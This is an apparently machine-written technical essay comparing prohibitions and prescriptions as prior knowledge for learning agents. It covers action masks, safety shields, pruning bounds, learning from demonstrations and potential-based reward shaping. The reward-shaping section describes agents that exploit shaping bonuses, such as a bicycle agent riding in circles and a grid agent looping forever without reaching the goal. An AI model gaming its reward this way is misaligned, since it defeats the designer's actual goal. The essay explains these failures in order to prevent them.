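# Prohibitions and Prescriptions as Prior Knowledge for Learning Agents

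## Two ways to give a learning agent knowledge in advance

A learning agent is a program that gets better at a task through experience. Its designer usually knows something about the task already, and can give the agent that knowledge as a prohibition (what not to do) or a prescription (what to do). Researchers use both in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error; in automated planning, where a program works out a sequence of actions before acting; and in agents built on language models, which receive their rules as plain text. The choice between the two affects how fast an agent learns, what it tries while learning and how well it performs in the end.

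### The agent and its task

This section uses terms from reinforcement learning. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a loop between an agent and its environment, which is everything outside the agent. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment responds with a new state and a number called the reward. The agent aims to collect as much reward as it can over the long run, so the rewards define its task.

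*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) uses a grid in which the goal cell gives a reward of +1, lava gives −200 and every other cell gives nothing. The example here uses the same rewards on a smaller grid, with three rows of four cells. The bottom row, from left to right, holds the start, two cells of lava and the goal. The other eight cells are safe floor. The state is the cell the agent stands in, and the actions are up, down, left and right. A move into the outer wall leaves the agent where it was. An episode (one attempt at the task) ends when the agent reaches the goal or lava. The shortest safe route takes five moves: up, right three times, down.

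The return is the total reward from a given moment on. Designers usually discount it, multiplying each reward by a factor such as 0.9 for every step of delay. On the five-move route the +1 arrives after four steps of delay, so the return from the start is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. A seven-move detour along the top row has a return of 0.9⁶, or about 0.53.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. A random policy gives each action a probability. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the action value, written Q(s,a), as the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. In the floor cell directly above the left-hand lava, if the agent plays perfectly after its next move, going right is worth 0.81, going up or left is worth 0.66, and going down is worth −200. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes reward,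 which measures how well the agent is doing at this instant, from value, which measures how well it will do in the long run. Three of the four moves in that cell earn the same immediate reward, zero, so only their values show that going right is best. An agent that had the right values for every cell would need no advice. But the agent has to estimate them from experience, and advice is useful because it can reduce how much experience the agent needs.

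### Three yardsticks

A learning agent is sample-efficient if it needs little interaction with the environment to reach a given performance. Many standard algorithms have poor sample efficiency. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) explains that most agents that learn action values must begin with random trials, and can favour good actions only after enough of them. On the lava grid, an agent that moves at random reaches the goal in about one episode in seventeen and ends the others in lava. It makes about 140 moves, on average, before its first success. These averages come from solving one linear equation per cell of the grid. If the three moves that lead into lava are removed, the same random agent needs about 70 moves and never enters lava. A recording of the shortest route reaches the +1 reward after five moves.

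Exploration means trying actions whose results the agent cannot yet predict. Murphy's survey describes the trade-off between taking an action the agent already knows to be good and taking one that might teach it something. A common compromise is to take the best-looking action most of the time and a random one with some small probability. If that probability is 10%, an agent in the cell above the lava still steps down on one visit in forty, even after it has learned that down is terrible. Prior knowledge also changes where the agent goes. An agent that only copies the five-move route never sees the top row, so it doesn't learn what to do if something pushes it there. If the designer only bars it from the lava, it can wander over the whole floor.

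Final policy quality is the return of the policy at the end of training, compared with that of the best possible policy. Murphy separates this from cumulative regret, which adds up every shortfall along the way. An agent can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. Suppose a designer forbids the lava and, to be safe, the two floor cells above it. The agent never falls in, so its training goes smoothly. But it can only learn the seven-move detour, so its return stays at 0.53, where 0.66 was possible, however long it trains.

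### What each form leaves open

A prohibition is prior knowledge that rules out or discourages an action in some states and leaves the other actions open. A prescription is prior knowledge that singles out an action, a path or a subgoal as the one to take or prefer. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* includes a prohibition in its example of a robot that collects empty cans. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go home to recharge. Recharging when the charge is high would always be foolish, so the example leaves "recharge" out of the action set for that state. The robot still has to learn whether to search or wait, which a prescription such as "when the charge is high, search" would have decided in advance.

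Prohibitions and prescriptions are closely related in logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) gives the traditional definition, on which a thing is forbidden exactly when its negation is obligatory. "Do not go down" and "you must do something other than go down" are therefore the same rule. The traditional scheme also calls whatever is neither obligatory nor forbidden "optional", and the practical difference between the two forms is how much they leave optional. If an agent has four moves, forbidding one leaves three optional, while prescribing one leaves none. Forbidding every move but one is the same as prescribing the one that remains.

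An action mask, a filter that gives listed actions probability zero in the current state, can express anything from a prohibition to a full prescription. Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*, write it as a function that returns 1 for a permitted action and 0 for any other. The mask can remove only impossible actions, or it can permit only actions within some distance M of what a rule of thumb suggests, so that at M = 0 the agent follows the rule. At its strictest, it permits only provably optimal actions. In their stock-keeping task, the agent chooses among eleven order sizes, from 0 to 100 units in steps of ten. One mask permits only orders within ten units of a standard restocking formula, which leaves at most three sizes. The number of remaining options matters, and I doubt it makes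 much difference whether we call this mask a ban on eight or more order sizes or a loose instruction to order about the usual amount.

### Bits per state

Information theory offers a way to count this. Suppose a state has n actions, exactly one of them is best, and the agent has no reason to favour any of them. Its uncertainty is log₂(n) bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with both answers equally likely. Forbidding k of the wrong actions leaves n − k candidates and an uncertainty of log₂(n − k). The prohibition has therefore supplied the difference:

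log₂(n) − log₂(n − k) = log₂(n/(n − k)) bits.

Naming the right action removes all the uncertainty and supplies the full log₂(n) bits.

With four possible moves, forbidding one gives the agent 0.42 bits of information, and prescribing the right one gives it 2. Forbidding a second move in the same cell adds 0.58 bits, and forbidding a third adds 1, for a total of 2. Each ban adds more than the one before it because fewer candidates remain. The gap between a single ban and a single prescription widens as the number of actions grows. With 64 actions, a ban gives 0.02 bits and a prescription gives 6.

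Ordinary classification, where a program learns to sort examples into classes, has the same asymmetry. *Learning from Complementary Labels* (2017) studies training data in which each label gives a class that the example does not belong to. With two classes, such a label is as informative as an ordinary one, but with more than two it is less informative. *Learning with Biased Complementary Labels* (2017) points out that a wrong class is often much easier to identify than the true one, especially when there are many classes. Much of the debate over whether to use prohibitions or prescriptions starts from this trade-off, because the statement a designer can make with confidence is often the less informative one.

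The bits are counted per state, so the total also depends on how many states a ban or prescription covers. On the lava grid, banning the three fatal moves supplies about 1.2 bits in all, while a recording of the five-move route supplies 10. But a ban that applies in five cells supplies 2.1 bits, slightly more than the 2 bits from a prescription that applies in one.

The number of bits also shows little about how much advice helps, because it measures only how far the advice narrows the choice. The ban on stepping down provides only 0.42 bits but spares the agent a loss of 200, while the advice to go right rather than up makes the difference between 0.81 and 0.66. The formula also assumes that the agent starts out considering every action equally likely to be best. If the agent already gives "down" a 1% chance of being the best move, forbidding it adds only about a hundredth of a bit. Finally,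 the formula assumes that only one action is right, which is false in most of the top row, where going right and going down are equally good. A prescription there discards a good move along with the bad ones.

### Sign, strength and scope

The sign of a piece of advice is whether it is a prescription ("do") or a prohibition ("do not"). People easily confuse sign with strength and scope, two properties that tend to occur with it. Strength is whether experience can override the advice. Enough contrary evidence can override soft knowledge, but nothing the agent learns can override hard knowledge. Scope is whether the advice covers one state or a whole class of them.

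People tend to think of a prohibition as hard and general, such as "never enter lava", and of a prescription as softer and more particular, such as one recorded route. An experiment that compares these two changes sign, hardness and generality at once, so its result cannot be attributed to sign alone. The other combinations are easy to build. For example, a designer can make a prohibition soft by attaching a small penalty to a move that the agent can still make, or make a prescription hard by using a script that moves the agent to the right in some cell regardless of its own estimates.

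Prior knowledge can also influence an agent's choices to different degrees. *Bayesian Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Prior Knowledge Rules* (2018) combines the agent's learned values with a set of prior rules, using an adjustable weight to set how much each counts in the choice of action. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives a reason to prefer weaker influence. If an expert could supply the optimal action in any state, the agent would have little need to learn, and the more useful kinds of knowledge still let an agent reach the best behaviour when they are somewhat wrong.

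A prohibition can be hard in its effect and still look like a penalty to the agent. When the agent in the grid of Abel and colleagues tries to step into lava, a supervising program blocks the move, leaves the agent in its cell and gives it a reward of −200 or worse. The prohibition is hard because the agent never enters the lava. But the agent receives no signal that the program intervened, so it observes only that the move left it in place and brought a large negative reward.

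A rule's scope depends mostly on how the designer writes it. Three separate bans can cover the three fatal moves on the small grid. The single rule "Never step into lava" covers the same moves and also applies to grids the agent has not seen, provided that some part of the system can recognise lava.

### Where the knowledge enters

Abel and colleagues point out that a person standing between an agent and its environment can alter the states the agent observes, the actions it sends and the rewards it receives. Other lists are based on the methods in use. *From Reward Shaping to Q-Shaping* (2024) names four common ones: imitating an expert, learning corrections to a ready-made controller, adding guiding rewards, and setting the starting action values. *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (2023) adds teachers, and people who remove or select actions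 during training. Knowledge can also be put into a planning program's search procedure or a language-model agent's prompt.

| Where it enters | As a prohibition | As a prescription |
|---|---|---|
| Action set | A mask removes an action; a shield blocks moves that would break a safety requirement | A mask leaves only one action |
| Reward | A penalty for an unwanted action | A bonus for progress towards a subgoal (reward shaping) |
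| Training data | Recorded mistakes, labelled as actions to avoid | Demonstrations for the agent to copy |
| Starting policy or values | A low starting value for an action | A high starting value, or a policy trained beforehand on an expert's choices |
| Search procedure | A control rule that discards any partial plan that violates it | A recipe for breaking the task into subtasks |
| Prompt | "Do not edit generated files" | "Run the tests before you finish" |

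Sources disagree about using the reward to supply prior knowledge. The survey *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes reward shaping as the most common way to build knowledge into reinforcement learning. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* advises against it. It argues that the reward should convey what the designer wants achieved, never how to achieve it, because a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game. It recommends putting the knowledge in the starting policy or the starting values instead. Both methods are soft, because the agent begins with the designer's opinion but can learn to depart from it.

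Three views on how to use these options recur in the research. The first is that designers should forbid what they know to be wrong and let the agent learn the rest. The second is that designers should show the agent what they know to be right, because this narrows its choices much further. The third is that whether the advice prohibits or prescribes matters less than keeping it open to revision, so that the agent can drop whatever turns out to be false.

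## The case for prohibitions

The case for prohibitions rests on two claims. Designers can often tell that an action is wrong without knowing which action is best. If they prohibit only wrong actions, the agent can still find the best policy.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, give the example of a self-driving car. Its engineers can state in advance that it must keep to the correct lane, stop at red lights and obey the speed limit. It is harder to write down how a particular driver wants to balance a quick journey against a smooth one, so they leave that to learning. Their hot-water tank example is similar. The engineers know that the tank must never overflow or run dry, and they know how fast water can flow in. They don't know exactly how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, so the agent has to learn how to run the tank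 using the least energy.

Abel and colleagues apply a rule of this kind to a simulated taxi, which cannot drop off its passenger anywhere except at the destination. A designer can write that rule without knowing the route. In *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) distinguish valid actions from optimal ones. An action is valid if its preconditions hold and it causes no catastrophe. The rules of a game let a character go downstairs only from a staircase, but the agent has to learn from experience whether going down is a good idea.

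The second claim follows from the definition of an optimal policy. If a ban leaves at least one optimal action in every state, the agent can still follow a policy that always picks one of those actions. That policy was optimal before the ban, and the ban adds no new policies, so the best possible return stays the same. On the lava grid, the ban on the three fatal moves meets this condition, but the wider ban on the floor cells above the lava does not.

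### How a mask works

A neural network policy usually gives each action a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) works through a task with one decision and four actions, each of which earns a reward of 1. All four logits start at 1.0, so each action starts with a probability of 0.25.

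Now suppose the third action is invalid. The mask replaces its logit with a very large negative number, such as minus 100 million. The exponential of that number is practically zero, so the other three actions each get a probability of 0.33.

The mask also changes what the agent learns. After the agent acts, a policy-gradient algorithm adjusts the logits to make rewarded actions more likely. The adjustment is proportional to the return (1 here) times the gradient of the chosen action's log-probability. With softmax, this gradient is 1 − p for the chosen action and −p for every other action, where p is that action's probability. If the agent chooses the first action, the numbers are as follows.

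| | Action 1 (chosen) | Action 2 | Action 3 (invalid) | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without the mask | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gradient without the mask | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Probability with the mask | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Gradient with the mask | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

The gradient computed with the mask is the true policy gradient of the masked policy, even though the mask comes from outside the network. The policy gradient theorem, which justifies these updates, requires the action probabilities to be a differentiable function of the network's parameters. Huang and Ontañón point out that in any given state the mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked probabilities are too.

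This holds only if the algorithm uses the masked probabilities both to choose the action and to compute the gradient. Huang and Ontañón also tried a "naive" version that chooses with the mask but computes the gradient without it. In the example, that version lowers the third logit by 0.25, although the agent could never have chosen the third action. In their experiments, the naive version made the policy change much more sharply from one update to the next than proper masking did. Proper masking also did better than penalties.

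Zabounidis and colleagues explain why it helps not to update an invalid action's logit, using the example of an agent in a corridor that leads to a staircase. The "descend" action achieves nothing in the corridor, so without a mask each update makes it less likely. Because the network uses the same parameters to compute its logits in every state, "descend" has also become unlikely at the staircase by the time the agent gets there and needs it.

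They prove a bound on this effect for softmax policies whose logits are linear in a shared set of features. If n actions start out equally likely, the probability of "descend" at the staircase is at most e^(−K)/n, where K is the total downward push carried over from the corridor. With four actions and K = 5, that probability falls from 25% to less than 0.2% before the agent has seen a staircase. The proof requires that the invalid action be worse than some valid action in every state the agent visits, and that the network's features at the staircase overlap with its features in those states. In deep networks, they measured a correlation of 0.4 to 0.8 between such features.

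A common remedy is to reward the agent for keeping its choices random, which stops the probability of "descend" from falling too low but makes learning less sample-efficient. A mask avoids this trade-off because masking an action produces no training update that lowers its probability. A penalty for an action in one state can discourage it in states where it is right, which is a reason to prefer hard prohibitions over soft ones when the designer is sure of the facts.

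### How to build a shield

How well a mask works depends on the list of actions used to build it. The rules of a game may provide that list, but often the dangerous action comes long before the accident. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a car heading for a cliff has to brake well before it reaches the edge. Abel and colleagues make the same point about human supervisors, who can stop a slow car at the last second but have to recognise the danger much earlier if the car is moving fast.

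A shield calculates in advance which actions to block. Researchers first devised shields for reactive systems, which respond continuously to their surroundings, and Alshiekh and colleagues were among the first to use them in reinforcement learning. Their shield treats the task as a game in which the environment may make the worst move open to it. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes how to solve such a game by working backwards. The program starts with the states that violate the safety requirement. It then adds every state from which the environment can force the agent into that set, and repeats this step until it finds no more. The shield permits an action only if all its possible outcomes lie outside the final set.

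In the water tank, an open valve lets in up to 2 litres per second and must stay open for at least three seconds, while the outflow may be zero. Opening it could therefore add 6 litres before anyone can close it. The tank holds 100 litres, and the shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93. The designer states only the requirement and the flow rates, and the program derives the 93-litre limit. It also derives that the valve must open when the level gets too low. The shield then leaves the agent only one action, so the prohibition has become a prescription.

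A worst-case shield is too strict when every action carries some small risk, so many current shields work with probabilities. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present a software toolkit, TempestPy, that builds them in four steps:

1. The designer supplies a model of the environment, with the probability of each outcome of each action. The model can leave out everything that has no bearing on safety.
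2. The designer states the safety requirement, such as "never enter lava".
3. The program computes the risk of each action in each state. This is the probability of violating the requirement if the agent takes the action and then behaves as safely as it can.
4. The designer sets a threshold, and the shield permits every action whose risk does not exceed it. If no action qualifies, the shield permits only the least risky ones.

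The third step has a simple formula. If P(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and m(s′) is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve from s′, then

risk(s,a) = Σ P(s′|s,a) × m(s′), summed over all next states s′.

Suppose the lava grid is slippery, and any move out of a cell directly above lava has a 10% chance of dropping the agent into the lava. Stepping into the first of these cells has a risk of 0.1, because the agent has to leave again and even the safest exit has that 10% chance of failing. Going on from there to the second has a risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. A shield with a threshold of 0.05 forbids both moves and leaves the seven-move detour along the top row. With a reward of −200 for lava, the detour is also the best policy on the slippery grid.

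Pranger and Könighofer tested their toolkit on a larger grid of this kind. On slippery tiles next to lava, the agent has a 10% chance of sliding off course. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for slipping into the lava. They trained some agents with shields, using thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, and others without, and averaged the results over five runs. The shields kept agents a minimum distance from the lava, and agents trained with either threshold earned high rewards early in training with few accidents. The unshielded agents also reached a reasonable reward, but they fell into the lava throughout training.

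The choice of threshold affects the quality of the final policy. Koenighofer and colleagues simulated a delivery drone that wind has a 5% chance of pushing off course at each step. Shields with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 let it fly between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls. With a threshold of zero, it flew all the way round the buildings and earned a lower final reward, because the shield removed actions that were slightly risky but still worth taking.

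The threshold also applies to each decision separately, so it does not limit the total risk. On the slippery lava grid, a threshold of 0.1 lets the agent step into the cell above the lava and out again any number of times. After ten visits, the probability that it has fallen in is 65%. Koenighofer and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but accept it because a shield that counts the risks already taken is harder to compute and tends to be more conservative. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows how to control the total by adding a risk level to the agent's state. Every policy inside its shield that depends only on this enlarged state is safe, and the best of them comes close to the highest return possible within the risk limit.

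All these guarantees depend on the model. A shield can ensure that the drone never enters a state labelled "collision", but, as Koenighofer and colleagues note, it cannot ensure that the drone's camera recognises an obstacle. TempestPy generates models automatically for its own grid worlds, but for other tasks someone has to write one, and the toolkit can handle only small state spaces. This weakens the claim that designers know what is wrong, because they usually know which outcomes are wrong, but finding out which actions lead there can take a great deal of work. Some researchers therefore learn the model from data, as in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), whose method keeps adjusting the shield as the agent gathers experience.

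### Blocking before the choice or correcting after it

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions, so it works as a mask. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action if it is unsafe. The replacement may be a fixed action such as braking, the safest action available, or the permitted action that the agent values most.

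Pre-shields need a learning algorithm that accepts a mask, and several popular algorithms have versions that do. The agent then makes the final choice among the safe actions. Post-shields work with any algorithm, including a policy that no longer learns. But they can disrupt learning, because the agent may receive a reward for an action it did not choose. Koenighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the reward to the action the shield carried out.

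The agent may also need to learn something about the action it proposed. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two options. One is to penalize the agent for proposing it, as Abel and colleagues do when their program blocks a step into lava. The other is to give the proposed action the same reward as its replacement, which gives the agent no reason to stop proposing it. With either option, the shield must stay in place after training, since nothing guarantees that the final policy will avoid unsafe actions without it.

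*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) found that pre-shielded agents outperformed post-shielded ones. However, only the pre-shielded agents trained with their shield, so the difference may come from that training rather than from where the shield acted.

Both types of shield are designed to interfere as little as possible. If the agent chooses a safe action, the shield leaves it unchanged. As long as the shield follows fixed rules, the shield and the environment together form a new environment, so an algorithm that would converge without a shield also converges with one. It converges to the best policy that the shield permits, which may be worse than the best policy overall.

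### Pruning with imperfect knowledge

So far, the designer has been certain about which actions are wrong. Abel and colleagues show that a designer with only rough knowledge can still remove bad actions without losing the best one. Let Q*(s,a) be the true value of an action if the agent acts perfectly afterwards, and let Q_H(s,a) be the designer's estimate of it, which is off by at most β. In each state, the designer keeps every action whose estimate is within 2β of the highest estimate and removes the rest.

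This rule never removes an optimal action. Let a* be optimal in state s, and let b be the action with the highest estimate. Then

Q_H(s,a*) ≥ Q*(s,a*) − β ≥ Q*(s,b) − β ≥ Q_H(s,b) − 2β.

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because a* is at least as good as b. The optimal action's estimate is therefore within 2β of the highest estimate, so the rule keeps that action.

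The rule also limits how bad the remaining actions can be. For any action a that it keeps,

Q*(s,a) ≥ Q_H(s,a) − β ≥ Q_H(s,b) − 3β ≥ Q_H(s,a*) − 3β ≥ Q*(s,a*) − 4β.

So every action that survives is at most 4β worse than the optimal one.

In the cell above the left-hand lava, on the grid without slipping, right is worth 0.81, up and left 0.66, and down −200. Suppose the designer estimates 0.71 for right, 0.75 for up, 0.66 for left and −200 for down, so that β = 0.1 covers all the errors. The highest estimate is 0.75, and the rule keeps every action estimated above 0.55, so it removes only "down". If the designer had used the same estimates to prescribe an action, the agent would have mistakenly gone up instead of right.

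Prescribing the best action here requires much more accurate estimates than prohibiting a bad one. The designer can be sure of picking the best action only if every estimate is within about 0.08 of the truth, because right and up differ by just 0.15. The pruning rule, however, is sure to remove "down" even if the estimates are off by as much as 50. This is perhaps the best argument for prohibitions, but it depends on a large gap in value. A designer with rough estimates cannot safely forbid an action that is only slightly worse than a good one.

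### The cost of repeated mistakes

The limit of 4β applies to a single action followed by perfect play. Abel and colleagues state it for the agent's whole policy, but their proof covers only one action, and an agent can make the same mistake at every step. Let D be the largest shortfall of such an agent's return, over all states, compared with the best possible return. The agent loses at most 4β on its current action. From the next step on it loses at most D, which the discount factor γ reduces to γD. So

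D ≤ 4β + γD, and therefore D ≤ 4β/(1 − γ).

With a discount factor of 0.9, the limit is 40β, and with 0.99 it is 400β.

An agent can lose this much. For example, a task might have one state and two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0.8 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, always taking the better action is worth 10, and always taking the worse one 8. If β is 0.05, the designer might rate the better action 0.05 too low and the worse one 0.05 too high. The two estimates then differ by 0.1, or 2β, so the rule keeps both actions. An agent that always takes the worse action loses 2, or 40β.

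An agent that keeps learning can avoid that loss, because the better action is still available and the agent can discover that it yields more reward. The bound describes the worst policy that the pruned action set allows, so it matters most for agents that stop learning early.

### When a supervisor preserves the optimum

Some prohibitions depend on what the agent has just done. *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* describes a wheeled robot with a faulty motor that is likely to break down if it turns right twice in a row. Its operators can forbid the second turn without forbidding right turns altogether. In the paper, a supervisor is a mechanism that disables actions, and it can take into account the whole sequence of actions that led to the current state.

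For deterministic, fully known environments, the paper proves that such a supervisor, when it enforces the rule exactly, preserves optimality if and only if the permitted behaviour "covers" the environment. This means that for every state other than the goal, and for every action in that state, at least one permitted sequence of actions reaches the state and then takes the action. Coverage matters because standard convergence proofs require the agent to keep trying every action in every state. The supervisor can still block an action after one route to a state if it allows that action after another route.

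The paper gives two examples on a four-by-four grid, with the start at the top left and the goal at the bottom right. In the first, the agent must not move right twice in a row. This rule covers the grid. An agent that has just moved right into the second cell of the top row cannot continue right, but it can if it reaches that cell by going down, right and up. In the second, the agent may move right only immediately after moving down. No downward move ends in the top row, so the agent can never move right there, and the rule fails the condition.

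The coverage condition is stricter than a designer may need. Under the rule that fails it, the agent can still reach the goal in six moves, the fewest possible, by alternating between down and right. A permanent ban on stepping into lava also fails the condition, because the agent never tries the banned move, but it still allows the best policy. Coverage guarantees that the agent can learn the true value of every action in the unrestricted task. If the designer only needs the final policy to perform well from a given start, it is enough for the rule to permit one optimal route.

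Meeting the condition does not guarantee that the agent can use what it learns. The learned values may be highest for two right moves in a row, which the supervisor will not allow.

### Where the goal comes from

One objection is that a prohibition does not specify where the goal is. An agent that stands still on the lava grid obeys every prohibition but never reaches the goal.

Supporters of shields reply that the reward supplies the goal. Alshiekh and colleagues designed their method so that the shield enforces the requirements engineers can state in advance, while learning optimises a measure of performance they may not know in advance. Koenighofer and colleagues count this separation as an advantage. The designer can leave the delivery address out of the drone's safety model, so a change of address does not require a new shield.

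Koenighofer and colleagues also explain how far a shield can help an agent reach a goal. "Never collide" is a safety property, meaning that any violation shows up after a finite number of steps. "Eventually reach the destination" is a liveness property, because however long the drone has taken, it might still arrive. A shield can keep the drone out of states that make arrival impossible, for example by stopping it from draining its battery too early. If the agent also keeps trying every permitted action from time to time, it will eventually reach the destination. Without that assumption, the shield has to force particular actions at some point, and it is hard to say when, because the agent might have arrived without help.

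The reply is right about the final policy, but "eventually" can be a very long time. Suppose a task requires ten correct moves in a row, each from four options, and any mistake sends the agent back to the beginning. The only reward comes at the end. An agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. Ten correct prohibitions, each ruling out one wrong move at a different step, improve this to about once in 59,000, an 18-fold gain. The agent still has no reward to learn from until it first succeeds, while someone who knows the ten moves could show them to it.

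## The case for prescriptions

Random search gets exponentially harder as a task gets longer. If the ten-move task at the end of the previous section had twenty moves instead, an agent choosing at random would succeed about once in a trillion attempts. Even if a designer ruled out two of the three wrong moves at every step, forty bans in all, the agent would succeed only about once in a million. A recording of the solution contains only twenty moves. Where rewards are rare and most actions make no progress, an agent usually needs someone to teach it what to do. *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* (2019) describes tasks of this kind, in which standard methods run for billions of steps without receiving any reward. Its agents solve them using demonstrations.

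Supporters of prescriptions also argue that showing a task is easier than listing its errors. Schaal observes in *Learning From Demonstration* that people rarely learn a task from scratch and take their first strategies from instruction or from watching others. Demonstrations may also exist already. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) point out in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* that data centres and recommendation systems usually have records of how an earlier controller ran them. Neither paper tests whether listing the errors would have been harder. For the self-driving car in the previous section, the traffic rules were easier to write down than a good driving style, but its engineers could also have shown the style by recording a good driver.

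### How demonstrations enter training

The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which treats each demonstration as a set of labelled examples, with states as inputs and the demonstrator's actions as labels. Training adjusts the network to make the demonstrated action more probable, usually by minimising −log p, where p is the probability the network gives that action. This update is the same as the policy-gradient update in the four-action masking example, with the demonstrated action as the chosen one and a return of 1. It raises the logit of the demonstrated action and lowers all the others, including those of actions that would have been just as good. A cloned policy can also drift into states that no demonstration covers, where its errors compound.

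Cloning can also serve as the first stage of training. AlphaGo, the program that defeated a top human expert at Go, first learned to predict expert moves from a set of 30 million. It then improved through reinforcement learning by playing against itself.

A third method keeps the demonstrations in use throughout training. Deep Q-learning trains a neural network to estimate action values. The agent stores its experience in a replay buffer and trains the network on samples from it. Hester and colleagues put human demonstrations into this buffer and never overwrite them. The network trains on the demonstrations alone for 750,000 updates before the agent takes its first action. After that, it trains on both the demonstrations and the agent's own experience.

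Each update on a demonstration minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

- The one-step loss compares the estimated value of an action with the reward that followed plus the discounted value of the next state.
- The ten-step loss does the same with the next ten rewards, so that a late reward reaches earlier states sooner.
- The margin loss pushes the value of the demonstrated action above the values of all the others.
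- The regularisation loss keeps the network's weights small, so that it doesn't simply memorise a small set of demonstrations.

The margin loss is what makes the agent imitate. If a_E is the demonstrator's action, the loss is

max over a of [Q(s,a) + m(a)] − Q(s,a_E),

where m(a) is 0 for the demonstrator's action and 0.8 for any other. Suppose that in the cell above the left-hand lava an untrained network rates right at 0.5, up at 0.6, left at 0.4 and down at 0.9. The demonstrator goes right. The largest value in the brackets is 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7, for down, so the loss is 1.7 − 0.5 = 1.2. It reaches zero only when the estimate for right is at least 0.8 above every other estimate.

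Without this loss, nothing would correct the 0.9 estimate for stepping into lava, because no demonstration includes that move. The one-step loss would even spread the error, since it uses the highest estimate in a state as that state's value. But on this grid, the true value of moving right is only 0.15 higher than that of moving up, so the margin loss also pulls the estimates away from the true values that the other losses push them toward.

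Hester and colleagues tested the method on 42 Atari games. One person played each game between three and twelve times, which gave between 5,574 and 75,472 demonstration steps per game. Over the first million steps of training, the agent with demonstrations outscored a strong agent without them in 41 games. The agent without demonstrations needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. Demonstrations helped most where rewards were rarest. In *Pitfall*, the method was the first to achieve a positive score. In *Private Eye*, it scored about 40,900, against a previous best of about 15,800.

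Performance depended heavily on how the demonstrations were used in training. In both games they tried, the researchers' method did better than one that only filled the replay buffer with demonstrations at the start and let new experience overwrite them. It also did better than one that kept the demonstrations but had no loss for imitating them.

### Paying for progress

A designer can also prescribe without demonstrating anything, by rewarding the agent for progress. This is called reward shaping, and a careless version can ruin the final policy. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quote their account of the first experiments. The agent earned a reward whenever it headed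 for the goal and received no penalty when it turned back, so it rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

The same thing can happen on the lava grid. Suppose the designer adds 0.5 for every move that brings the agent closer to the goal, counting cells and ignoring the lava. In the cell above the goal, moving down earns 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 and ends the episode. The agent could instead step left, then right, and repeat this forever, earning 0.5 on every second move. The return is then 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …), or about 2.37, so an agent that learns this task perfectly will never enter the goal.

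Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of this sort to shaping rewards that lack a particular form. In that form, the designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which says how promising the state is. A move from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. The agent gains when it moves to a more promising state and pays when it moves back.

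Suppose the four cells of the middle row have potentials of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, from left to right, and the goal has a potential of 0. In the cell above the goal, stepping left now earns 0.9 × 1 − 1.5 = −0.6. Stepping right again earns 0.9 × 1.5 − 1 = 0.35. With discounting, each round trip loses 0.285, and repeating it forever has a return of −1.5. Moving down to the goal earns 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1.5 = −0.5. Without shaping, moving down would be worth 1 and going back and forth would be worth 0. Shaping lowers both by 1.5, the potential of the cell the agent is in, so moving down is still better by 1.

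The same holds for every policy in every task. Take any path through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, where the episode ends. The discounted sum of the shaping rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so do γ²Φ(s₂) and every later term except the last. The sum collapses, or telescopes, to

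γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

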